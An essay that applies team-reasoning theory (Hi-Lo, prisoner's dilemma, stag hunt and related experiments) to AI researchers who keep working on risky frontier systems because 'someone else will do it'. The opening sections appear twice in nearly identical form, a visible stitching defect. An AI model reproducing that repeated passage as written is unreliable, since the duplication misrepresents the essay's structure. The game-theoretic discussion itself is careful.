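# Team Reasoning and Joint Action in the AI Research Community

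## What one researcher asks and what a group asks

Team reasoning is a theory of how people choose when the outcome depends on what several of them do. A person who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", works out the best feasible combination of actions for her group, and then does her part in it. This description is close to the economist Michael Bacharach's wording, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* take as their starting point. Economists and philosophers developed the theory because standard game theory, in which each person asks only what she herself should do, cannot account for some choices that look plainly sensible. Most of the examples are two-person puzzles, but Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, also consider larger cases, such as whether to vote, give to a public appeal, or burn less carbon fuel.

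A researcher at one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems may believe that her field is creating a risk of catastrophe. She may also believe that if she left, someone else would do her work and the risk would be the same.

### "Someone else will do it"

Researchers who see such a risk are easy to find. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. It also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of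 advanced AI. The narrower question got the higher estimate, so I would not rely heavily on either survey figure.

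## What one researcher asks and what a group asks

Team reasoning is a theory of how people choose when the outcome depends on what several of them do. A person who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", works out the best feasible combination of actions for her group, and then does her part. This description is close to the wording of the economist Michael Bacharach, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* take as their starting point. Economists and philosophers developed the theory because standard game theory, in which each person asks only what she should do, cannot account for some choices that look plainly sensible. Most of the examples are two-person puzzles, but Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, also consider larger cases, such as whether to vote, give to a public appeal, or burn less carbon fuel.

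AI research can look much the same from the inside. A researcher at one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems might believe that her field is creating a risk of catastrophe, but also that if she left, someone else would do her work and the risk would be the same.

### "Someone else will do it"

Some AI researchers do see such a risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 per cent when the question was specifically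 about losing control of advanced AI. The narrower question should not have produced the higher estimate, so neither figure is very reliable. Many people at such companies disagree that the risk is serious. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that some of them believe humanity will always be able to control its models, however powerful they become. The puzzle arises as long as one researcher takes the risk seriously, whether or not that researcher is right.

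Her other belief is that her leaving would change almost nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research lies behind much of today's AI, has said something similar about his own work. In 2023 he said that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it, Fortune (2023) reported. By December 2025 he was estimating that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", according to TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025). His main reason for not feeling guilty, though, was that he had not been very aware of the risks at the time. In the same conversation he pointed out that a large number of people working together had developed AI. If each of them could truthfully claim to have sped things up by only a week or two, then none of them mattered much individually, even though together they made AI.

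Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and resigned in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a post in which he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several replies to the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more skilled person means more work done. And even if the work would get done either way, common-sense morality is a reason not to do harmful work oneself.

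The points about hiring seem right, but they show only that our researcher's departure would have a small effect rather than none. If it delays her employer by a few weeks, that is still little compared with her career, or with whatever good she thinks she does from the inside. The moral point is serious, but it concerns her own part in the harm, and she could act on it without reducing the risk.

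Whole companies reason the same way. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* describes the thought that if we slow down, someone else will get there anyway, so it is better that we, the responsible ones, get there first.

### Two questions about the same facts

Suppose a thousand researchers do the work, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they all carry on but 5 per cent if they all hold back until safety research catches up. If only one of them leaves, her employer fills the post and the risk stays at almost exactly 10 per cent.

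When the researcher asks "what difference do I make?", she compares a world in which a thousand people carry on with one in which 999 do, and finds almost no difference. When she asks "what should we do?", she compares everything the thousand could do together, including all of them holding back, and finds that five percentage points of risk are at stake. Both calculations are correct and use the same facts.

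Nor can she get from one answer to the other by multiplying. A thousand times "almost nothing" may still be almost nothing, because each of those small effects assumes that the other 999 are there to fill the gap. "Someone else will do it" is a claim about how other people will act. For one researcher deciding alone, it is a fixed feature of her situation. For the thousand deciding together, it is part of what they are deciding. (This works only so far as the replacements come from among the thousand. If employers can hire freely from outside, holding back buys less.)

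Knowing what the group should do does not yet tell the researcher what she should do, because she controls only one action out of a thousand. She needs an argument to get from "we should hold back" to "I should hold back," and game theory shows why that argument is hard to make.

### Three games

A payoff table shows each player's payoff for each combination of actions. In the tables below, A chooses the row and B the column, and A's payoff comes first. A payoff measures how far an outcome achieves what the player wants, which may well include good things for other people. A joint plan assigns an action to each player.

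A player's *best reply* is the action that gives her the most, given what the others do. One action *dominates* another if it gives her more no matter what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint plan in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no one can gain by changing only her own action.

In Hi-Lo the players gain only by matching, and one match is better for both. These are the payoffs that Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, uses:

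| Hi-Lo | B: high | B: low |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hardly anyone finds this game difficult to play, but it is a problem for the theory. Each option is the best reply to itself, so both players choosing high and both choosing low are Nash equilibria. If A thinks B will play high with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p* from high and 1 − *p* from low, so she does better by playing high when *p* is above one third. But she can't work out *p* just from knowing that B is rational. A rational B will play high if he expects her to play high and low if he expects her to play low, and what he expects depends on what he thinks she expects of him.

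The circularity remains even if the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Even then, as Gold and Sugden insist, no series of valid steps leads a player to conclude that she ought to choose high. They add that many people find this incredible.

Common knowledge is more than everybody knowing the same thing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of it, in 1969. Coxon's resignation roughly illustrates the idea. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a reprint of a New York Times story. "It's just public-facing now." Many researchers already had the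 worry and had shared it in private. After the post, a researcher at one company could be more confident that people at the others knew about it and knew that she did too.

The prisoner's dilemma adds a temptation. The payoffs are again Gold's:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and likewise for B, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each then gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Derek Parfit's each-we dilemmas extend this pattern to people with all sorts of aims. Each player can correctly reason that defecting is best for her and that joint defection is not best for the two of them. Gold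 and Sugden think the argument between these two positions ends in a stand-off.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A: hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so "all stag" and "all hare" are both Nash equilibria. Hare is the safe choice because it is worth 2 whatever the other does, while hunting stag alone yields nothing. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 3*p* to her on average, so it makes sense to join him only if *p* is more than two thirds.

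Selfishness explains only part of the problem, so a researcher who already cares about everyone still faces the rest. Suppose each player cares only about the sum of the two payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma then disappears. Joint cooperation is worth 6 to each player, one-sided cooperation 4 and joint defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Hi-Lo stays exactly as puzzling, with payoffs of 4 and 2 in place of 2 and 1. The stag hunt becomes easier but remains a problem. Two stag hunters now produce 6, two hare hunters 4 and a mismatched pair 2, so hare is still the best reply to hare, but the confidence A needs that the other will hunt stag falls from two thirds to one third. In both remaining games, A can care about everyone and still not know which of two stable plans the other player is following.

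Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because no single company can risk slowing down alone. But the same is true in a stag hunt, where hunting stag alone is the worst thing a player can do. The two games differ in whether a company would keep racing if it knew that its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, whereas in a stag hunt it would gladly stop too, and the obstacle is the lack of good reason to trust the others. According to two people interviewed by The New York Times, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff in September 2026 that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, which describes a stag hunt if he meant it.

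The same test applies to our researcher. She might want to carry on even if everyone else held back, for the money or the pleasure of discovery. Or she might carry on only because she dreads being the one person who holds back. In both cases "everyone carries on" can be a Nash equilibrium, no matter how much the people in it dislike it. It is then true that "it's happening anyway", partly because so many people act on that belief.

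### Where the idea came from

Moral philosophers raised the "we" question before economists did. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about the greatest total good, and some of them noticed that each member of a group might do the best she could, given what the others were doing, while the group missed a better outcome. This happens in Hi-Lo when both players are stuck on low. David Hodgson set out the Hi-Lo problem in 1967. In 1980 Donald Regan took the utilitarian goal for granted and asked whether utilitarians ought to reason as individuals or as a group. Margaret Gilbert and Susan Hurley each published a version of the idea in 1989. Hurley challenged decision theorists most directly, arguing that a theory of rational choice should address which unit ought to choose, rather than assume that it is always a single person.

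The economist Robert Sugden, starting in 1993, and Bacharach, in a 1999 paper and the book *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), separately developed these ideas into a theory of games. They disagreed about a good deal, including whether a person chooses to see herself as part of a team or it simply happens to her. As late as 2007, Gold and Sugden wrote that mainstream decision theorists had ignored team reasoning. That has changed somewhat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* now has a section on it.

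### Not "what if everyone did that?"

The question "what should we do?" sounds like the old rebuke "what if everyone did that?", and the two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

The two questions differ when people need to do different things. Gold gives the example of two people who go to New York together, one buying the tickets and the other booking the hotel. With two people and two jobs, there are four joint plans. "What if everyone did that?" covers only the two in which both people do the same job, and neither of those provides both tickets and a hotel. The other two plans work because each person does a different job. With ten people and two possible actions each, there are 1,024 joint plans, and everyone does the same thing in only two of them.

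So the researcher who asks what "we" should do is asking about a joint plan, which can include both people who leave and people who stay. This is different from asking what would happen if every AI researcher resigned. That would empty the safety and security teams along with the rest. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, told AI workers in September 2026 that they might be asking whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

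The rebuke is also about an imaginary world. Someone who follows it will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when she knows her opponent will defect, because it doesn't take into account what he will actually do. The "we" question is about actual people, with their existing jobs and rivals, and the answer is a plan for them to carry out. In the simplest version of the theory that Gold and Sugden set out, a member can conclude that she should do her part only if it is common knowledge that every member sees the group as a single unit with a single aim. A researcher who is alone in seeing her field that way therefore can't draw that conclusion.

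## How team reasoning selects an action

A researcher who has concluded that "we should hold back" still needs a way to get to "I should hold back". Gold and Sugden provide one by writing out team reasoning as premises and a conclusion. In slightly simpler words than theirs:

1. We are the members of a group.
2. Each of us identifies with the group, meaning that she thinks of it as a single unit pursuing a single aim.
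3. Each of us wants to achieve that aim as fully as possible.
4. One joint plan achieves it better than any other.

*Conclusion:* each of us should do her part in that plan.

They imagine an open meeting where someone reads out each premise, everyone acknowledges it, and someone then announces the conclusion. Nobody there can doubt that the others accept the premises, because everyone has just watched them do it. For a person who decides alone, without such a meeting, they write a second version, which requires common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group, that everyone wants the aim, and that the plan is the best one. She can then conclude "I should do my part".

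The "should" is about means, since anyone reasoning this way takes the aim as given and works out how to achieve it. A gang of burglars can therefore team reason just as a rescue party can. Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case in which the group has one member. The premise about identification then becomes "I see myself as someone who acts", and the rest is a person choosing the best means to her own ends. Gold and Sugden use this to answer the suspicion that team reasoning isn't really reasoning. It has the same form as the reasoning that economists already accept, but differs in who is taken to be acting.

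An easily overlooked premise of team reasoning is that there is a single best plan, and often there isn't. Suppose the best outcome for ten researchers is for any five to stay in their jobs and the other five to leave. Then 252 joint plans are equally good, and none of the researchers can work out from the premises whether she should stay or leave. Gold and Sugden leave such cases open.

### The two games again

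In Hi-Lo, the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so it is clear what is good for the pair. The single best plan is for both to choose high. If A and B identify with the pair, and this is common knowledge, each concludes that he or she should choose high.

A did not have to estimate how likely B was to choose high. Best-reply reasoning requires that estimate but cannot supply it, so it concludes only "if I expect him to choose high, I should choose high", and likewise for low. Jurgis Karpus and Gold point out that Hi-Lo has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with a one-in-three chance of choosing high. Each player's expected payoff is then two thirds, which is less than if both chose low, but neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

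The team reasoner does form an expectation about B. He accepts the same premises, so she can infer that he will reach the same conclusion. But this expectation comes from her team reasoning, and she doesn't need it to begin. Gold describes team reasoning as "de-conditionalizing" the players' choices.

In the prisoner's dilemma, team reasoning needs one more assumption about how to combine two people's interests when they conflict. Suppose the pair aims to maximize their average payoff. In Gold's table, the average is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if both defect. Joint cooperation is the single best plan, so each player should cooperate.

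*Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2006) describes a realistic case in which two people fish the same waters over two seasons. What they can catch in the second season depends on what they leave in the first. Each does better by taking a large first catch, whatever the other does. But if both do so, they deplete the stock, and both are worse off than if they had fished moderately. Fishers who reason as a team will each take the moderate catch.

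This result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 4, one-sided cooperation would average 3.5 and beat joint cooperation. There would then be two best plans, one with A as the defector and one with B, and team reasoning would not select between them. Game theorists usually define the prisoner's dilemma to exclude such cases, but they can arise in real situations.

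### Treating the other player as a coin toss

Defenders of standard game theory have replies to the Hi-Lo problem that don't involve teams. The simplest is that if a player has no idea what the other will choose, she should treat high and low as equally likely. High is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 to her, and low is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she chooses high.

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson examine this reply using a rescue case. Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides and cannot talk to each other. Two children are in one room and one child is in another, and a rescue succeeds only if both adults go to the same room. This is a Hi-Lo game with lives saved as the payoffs.

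The coin-toss rule sends them both to the right room, but it relies on contradictory beliefs. Agnetha starts by giving Benny a 50 per cent chance of heading for the two children. She also knows that he is rational and follows the same rule, so she can work out that he is certain to head for them, which contradicts the belief she started with. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that the rule suits a gamble against nature, which has no expectations, but not a game in which the other player is forming expectations about Agnetha.

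The philosopher Stephanie Collins has defended something like the view that the 50 per cent is only a first guess, which each of them revises upwards. She calls this "ratcheting up". Blomberg and Petersson reply that nobody can start from the premise that the chance is 50 per cent and validly infer that it is higher. Collins may be right if she is describing how people's confidence grows, but it is unclear why that growth would be rational.

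I think they are right, and the arithmetic of Hi-Lo shows why. High is the better choice whenever the chance that the other player will choose it is above one third. Players who start with a guess of 50 per cent will therefore reason step by step to certainty that both will choose high, while players who start with 20 per cent will become certain that both will choose low. Both conclusions are consistent, and which one the players reach depends on their first guess. They have no evidence for any particular guess.

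In the stag hunt, by contrast, the rule favours hunting hare. If the other player is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, hunting stag is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and hunting hare is worth 2. Blomberg and Petersson count this against the rule. This seems to me a weaker objection than the inconsistency, because hunting hare is a reasonable precaution with a stranger. But it does show that the rule favours high in Hi-Lo only because of the particular payoffs, not because high is best for both players.

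A player could avoid the contradiction by assuming that the other is less rational than she is. If she thinks he picks at random, she should choose high, and if he expects her to think so, he should choose high too. Psychologists and economists have built a family of models on this idea, called cognitive hierarchy theory, and experimenters have tested it against team reasoning. But the idea is a weak defence of standard game theory, because each player gets the right answer by underestimating the other. Gold and Sugden observe that it is odd if people can solve such a simple game only by being less than perfectly rational.

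### "High just stands out"

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people are very good at coordinating on whatever option stands out. In Hi-Lo, High stands out because it has the highest payoff, so perhaps each player can expect the other to notice this.

Blomberg and Petersson answer that low also stands out, as the worst of the equilibria. The best outcome probably stands out more than the worst. But the philosopher Margaret Gilbert pointed out that even if a combination of choices stands out to both players and both know it, neither player has a reason to do their part unless they expect the other to do theirs. Salience may well explain why people choose high, but it doesn't show that they have a reason to.

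John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried the direct route and added a new principle to game theory: where one equilibrium is best for everybody, rational players choose it. According to Gold and Colman, they regarded this as a temporary fix, and Harsanyi later dropped it because of an argument by Robert Aumann. Aumann used a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 9 each, two hare hunters get 7 each, and a hare hunter whose partner goes after the stag gets 8, perhaps because nobody else is chasing the same hares. The lone stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose the players talk beforehand and both promise to hunt stag. Each of them wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, so she would make the promise even if she meant to break it. The promise is therefore no evidence of what she will do, and two cautious players may still go after hares. (In the version with payoffs of 3,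 2 and 0, a hare hunter gets 2 either way and gains nothing by misleading the other, so the argument has less force.)

Another proposal is that people work out what they would agree to if they could bargain, and then do it. In Hi-Lo they would agree on high. Gold and Colman object that no one has actually bargained. They borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about imaginary social contracts, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

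This objection could also be raised against team reasoning, by asking why the fact that a plan is best for us gives me a reason to do my part. The answer depends on the premise about identification. If A thinks of the pair as the thing that acts, then choosing the best joint plan is choosing the best means to an end, and her own action is part of that choice. Without the premise, she has no more reason to choose high than a player who notices that it stands out, so people who reject the premise have no reason to accept the conclusion.

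### Why caring about the other player is not enough

Team reasoning is different from being less selfish, although being less selfish is enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from Gold's table. Players who care only about the total payoff will cooperate, and even a weaker concern for the other player is enough. Suppose A gives a weight of *w* to B's payoff and 1 − *w* to her own. If B cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 4(1 − *w*). If B defects, cooperating is worth 4*w* and defecting is worth 1. In both cases, cooperating is better when *w* is more than a quarter.

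Gold and Colman show that Hi-Lo stays the same whatever weight players give to each other's payoffs, because any weighted average of two equal payoffs is that same payoff. Gold and Sugden explain that other social motives don't help either. A player who dislikes inequality has no objection to any outcome, because both players always get the same payoff. A player who likes to return kindness has no reason to switch from low when both are playing it, because each is already doing as much for the other as possible, given the other's choice.

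Nor does altruism get rid of every prisoner's dilemma. Gold and Sugden give an example in which joint cooperation pays 8 each and joint defection 6 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the person he exploits gets nothing. If both players care only about the average, the table becomes:

| Averaged payoffs | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **A: defect** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

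Each person's best reply is now to do what the other does. This is a variant of Hi-Lo, and two people who care equally about each other can still be stuck defecting, with 6 each. Altruism is enough only when one person cooperating alone is better for the pair than neither cooperating, which is true in Gold's table (2 against 1) but not here (5 against 6). Gold and Colman say that averaging the payoffs most often used for the prisoner's dilemma, 5, 3, 1 and 0, also produces a Hi-Lo game. That appears to be a slip, since the averages are 3 for joint cooperation, 2.5 for one-sided cooperation and 1 for joint defection, which makes cooperation dominant.

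An AI researcher may well be in the situation shown in the table above. She might think that the world would be safer if all her colleagues held back, but slightly more dangerous if she alone left, because a less careful person would take her place. In that case, however much she cares about humanity, her best reply to everyone else carrying on is to carry on too. Bacharach called someone in this position a "team benefactor". Unlike a team reasoner, she takes the others' behaviour as given when she asks what she should do for the group.

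### Is it magical thinking?

Some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they feel that their choice will somehow lead the other player to cooperate too. Economists and philosophers call this magical thinking. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, used it to model behaviour in prisoner's dilemmas and worked out exactly what pattern of choices it implies.

A might seem to have a good reason to cooperate if she thinks that B is a lot like her and so will probably choose whatever she chooses. If she puts the chance of a match at *q*, the expected value of cooperating is 3*q* and that of defecting is *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above two thirds. At 90 per cent, its expected value is 2.7, compared with 1.3 for defecting.

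Most decision theorists think this is a mistake, though it has long been debated. B's choice may be correlated with A's, but A doesn't cause it. If A learns that she is inclined to defect, that may suggest B is too, but it doesn't make defecting any less profitable for her.

Team reasoning does not make the same mistake, though critics sometimes think it does because a team reasoner also expects the other player to act as she does. Gold and Sugden's premises don't link B's choice to hers. She expects him to cooperate because he identifies with the pair and can see which plan is best. If she changed her mind at the last moment and defected, she would still expect him to cooperate and to collect 4 herself, whereas a magical thinker would expect him to defect as well. Likewise, our researcher is thinking magically if she holds back because she imagines that people like her will then turn out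 to have held back too, but not if she holds back because she has good grounds for thinking that her colleagues share an aim and are carrying out a plan.

### Choosing an action that is worse for oneself

The team reasoner in a prisoner's dilemma therefore knowingly chooses a dominated action. The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks no rational person can do this, and that anyone who argues otherwise is offering "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

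Binmore argues that A's payoffs already include everything she cares about, such as fairness and B's welfare, so she has no reason left not to defect, which is the dominant action. When real people cooperate, he concludes that their real payoffs don't form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the sums of money or years in prison may. In his view, the economist's first job is to find the game they are actually playing.

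Gold and Sugden accept most of this. They agree that rationality means choosing good means to one's ends, and that a person who sees herself as acting alone should defect. In their view, the table shows what each player wants *as an individual agent*. When A sees the pair as the agent, both the payoffs and the agent making the choice are different. Binmore's framework allows for new payoffs but doesn't allow a change in who is acting, and without that change he cannot get the result in Hi-Lo or in the averaged game with 8, 5 and 6.

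This also explains how a player can argue both "I should defect" and "we should not both defect" without contradicting herself in the ordinary way. Each argument assumes a different answer to who is acting, and she cannot reason from both at once. She may feel drawn to both, but working out the best means to an end won't tell her which to adopt. Bacharach compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Someone who finds defecting obviously rational and someone who finds cooperating obviously rational can both be right about what they see.

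This defence shows only that cooperating is rational for someone who already identifies with the pair, and Binmore can still ask why she should identify with it. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks she can settle this by asking whether identifying with the pair would serve her goals better, because for them every goal already belongs to some agent. Hurley thought that a person could choose the unit of agency that best achieves her goals, but Gold objects that this favours the individual's goals over the group's before the choice has begun. Gold and Colman think any case for identifying with a group will probably be a moral one.

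Defenders of team reasoning also argue that the individual is not the obvious unit of agency. Economists often model a person as a series of selves, one for each moment. Tonight's self would enjoy going out, but a later self would fail an exam as a result. If every self does what suits it best, the person does badly, much as the two players do in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet hardly anyone thinks it is irrational to stay in and study. We treat the person over time as the agent, although tonight's self makes the choice. The comparison is imperfect, because the student will eventually enjoy passing the exam herself, while one player in a prisoner's dilemma may never share in what the other gains. But it does weaken Binmore's position somewhat, since he also has to assume a unit of agency and cannot derive it from the definition of a payoff.

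The dispute matters less outside the prisoner's dilemma. In Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, doing one's part is the best reply if the others do theirs, so someone who agrees with Binmore that nobody should choose a dominated action could still use team reasoning to choose between equilibria. The same is true for a researcher who would gladly hold back if her colleagues did, but if she would rather carry on while everyone else holds back, doing her part means giving up something she could have had by carrying on.

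## What experiments show about team reasoning

People might reason as a team even if nobody can prove that it is rational to do so. Whether they do is hard to test, because experimenters can see what someone chooses but not the reasoning behind it, and most of the choices that team reasoning recommends have other possible explanations.

Many people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they play only once and, as Gold and Colman report, in versions with more than two players. This does not show that they are using team reasoning, since a player may cooperate because she cares about the other person, or out of a habit that serves her well outside the laboratory. Gold explains that it would not settle the matter if cooperation rose when players were made to feel like a group. People who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and to expect more cooperation from them,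 and either of these could increase cooperation without team reasoning.

Hi-Lo rules out altruism as an explanation because the players' payoffs are always equal. In one set of Hi-Lo tasks that Gold cites, 54 of 56 participants chose high. That rate is so close to 100% that an experimenter could barely raise it by strengthening the players' sense of being a group. The result is also consistent with a rival theory, which predicts that players will choose high too.

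### Guessing how far the other player thinks

The rival to team reasoning is level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other player and, in the usual version, picks at random. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses the best reply to random play. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on, although according to Gold nobody has found players above level 2. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player replies to a mixture of all the levels below her own.

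In Hi-Lo, level-k reasoners at level 1 and above all choose high, as team reasoners do. Level-k reasoning could therefore correctly describe what people do, even if it cannot show that high is the *rational* choice. To tell the two kinds of reasoning apart, an experiment needs a game in which they would lead to different choices.

### Cooperating against the only equilibrium

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested team reasoning directly against standard game theory in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*. They used games with a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. The 81 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played for money with an unidentified person in the same room.

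In the first experiment, each game came with a short story and five ways of assigning money to oneself and one's partner. Each player received what she had assigned to herself plus what her partner had assigned to her. In a story about collecting for charity, one option gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, while another gave £6 to the chooser and £4 to the partner. Whatever the partner chose, the second option earned the chooser £1 more than the first and the partner £2 less. If both chose the first, they got £11 each, and if both chose the second, they got £10 each. The first option was best for the pair, and 59 per cent of players chose it, while 35 per cent chose the second. In a story about a campaign against a test site for genetically modified crops, the figures were 49 and 36 per cent.

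Two other stories, about a prize draw and a game of poker, reversed these proportions. Only 23 and 22 per cent chose what was best for the pair, and more than half chose what was best for themselves. Yet cooperation brought a larger benefit in these two games. By giving up £1, a player could give her partner an extra £4 in the prize draw and £3 in the poker game, compared with £2 in the charity game. Players kept the money in every game, including the one about charity, so the stories seem to have influenced their choices more than the payoffs did. Bacharach would expect this, since he thought that people team reason when they see a decision as a problem for "us", but a story about charity might also just make people feel generous.

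In the second experiment, the same 81 people played five games without the stories. Each game had three options: C, which was best for the pair if both chose it; E, which led to the only Nash equilibrium; and D, which did neither. The last column below shows the choice a level-1 player would make, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best reply to a random partner |
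|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority chose C in every game, which counts against the view that people play Nash equilibria but is less clearly evidence for team reasoning. The strongest result comes from game 4, where C is also the best choice for a player who assumes her partner chooses at random. C would then earn her £7.33 on average, compared with £6.67 for E and £6 for D. In game 3, C and D are equally good against a random partner, and 95 per cent of players chose one or the other. Colman and colleagues found a highly significant difference in that game, but their test compared C only with E, leaving out the 32 people who chose D.

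Sugden similarly objected at the time that cognitive hierarchy theory would also predict the players' behaviour. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, add that the games may have been too hard. A player had to take in nine pairs of payoffs, and many may have given up working out what their partners would do.

This objection is much weaker for game 5, where 54 per cent of players chose C even though E pays more whatever the partner does. No level-k player above level 0 would choose C, and the players were not choosing at random, because nobody chose D. The players also wrote down what they expected their partners to do, and in each game at least three quarters of those who chose C expected C in return. Against a partner who chose C, they could always have earned £1 more by choosing something else, so if they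 reported their expectations honestly, most of them knowingly gave up that money.

A team reasoner would do that, but so would someone who wanted to be kind or fair to her partner, so Game 5 provides no evidence against altruism, though it is good evidence against shallow guessing.

### Four tens and a nine

Coordination games in which both players always receive the same amount can rule out altruism as an explanation for what they choose. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) used such games to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. Sugden, a founder of team reasoning, was a co-author, so he was testing his own theory.

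In a typical game, two players choose separately from five options. Four of the options pay 10 to each player if both choose the same one, and the fifth pays 9 to each if both choose it. A mismatch pays nothing. The labels on the options differ only in ways that are hard to describe, so the players cannot single out one of the four options that pay 10.

A team reasoner should choose the nine. If both players choose a ten, they will pick the same one only a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 2.5, whereas they can both find the nine every time. A level-1 player should choose a ten, because a random partner is equally likely to choose any of the five options and a ten is worth slightly more. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose a ten, so she would expect to get nothing by choosing the nine.

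Bardsley and colleagues ran one experiment in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. According to Faillo and colleagues, large majorities in Amsterdam chose as team reasoning predicts, but in Nottingham choices were spread about evenly across all the options. An even spread fits neither team reasoning nor cognitive hierarchy theory. Taking all the tasks together, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

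The researchers guessed that the difference came from other coordination games the players faced in between these ones. In those games every match paid the same, so only the labels could help players coordinate. In Amsterdam, the labels made one option the odd one out, so players may have got used to looking for the odd one out and then noticed that the nine was unique. In Nottingham, the labels didn't make any option stand out in this way. If this guess is right, many people will not see that a slightly worse option is the best plan for the pair unless something draws their attention to it.

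The labels also provided evidence. A level-k player who relies on labels should choose whatever naturally attracts people, or whatever she thinks attracts them. But people who try to match often choose something else. An earlier experiment, which Bardsley and Ule (below) describe, found that players who had to name the same whole number tended to say 1, although 1 was not the most popular choice among people who could name any number. In another task, players had to match on Ford, Ferrari, Porsche or Jaguar, and most often chose Ford, which is the only ordinary car on the list but not the most attractive.

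Even this result has a second explanation. Suppose a player sees just two options, "the ordinary make" and "a luxury make", and thinks her partner is equally likely to go for either. Ford is then the better bet, because a partner who goes for a luxury make could pick any of three. She chooses Ford, as a team reasoner would, but only by responding to what she expects her partner to do.

### When the partner really is random

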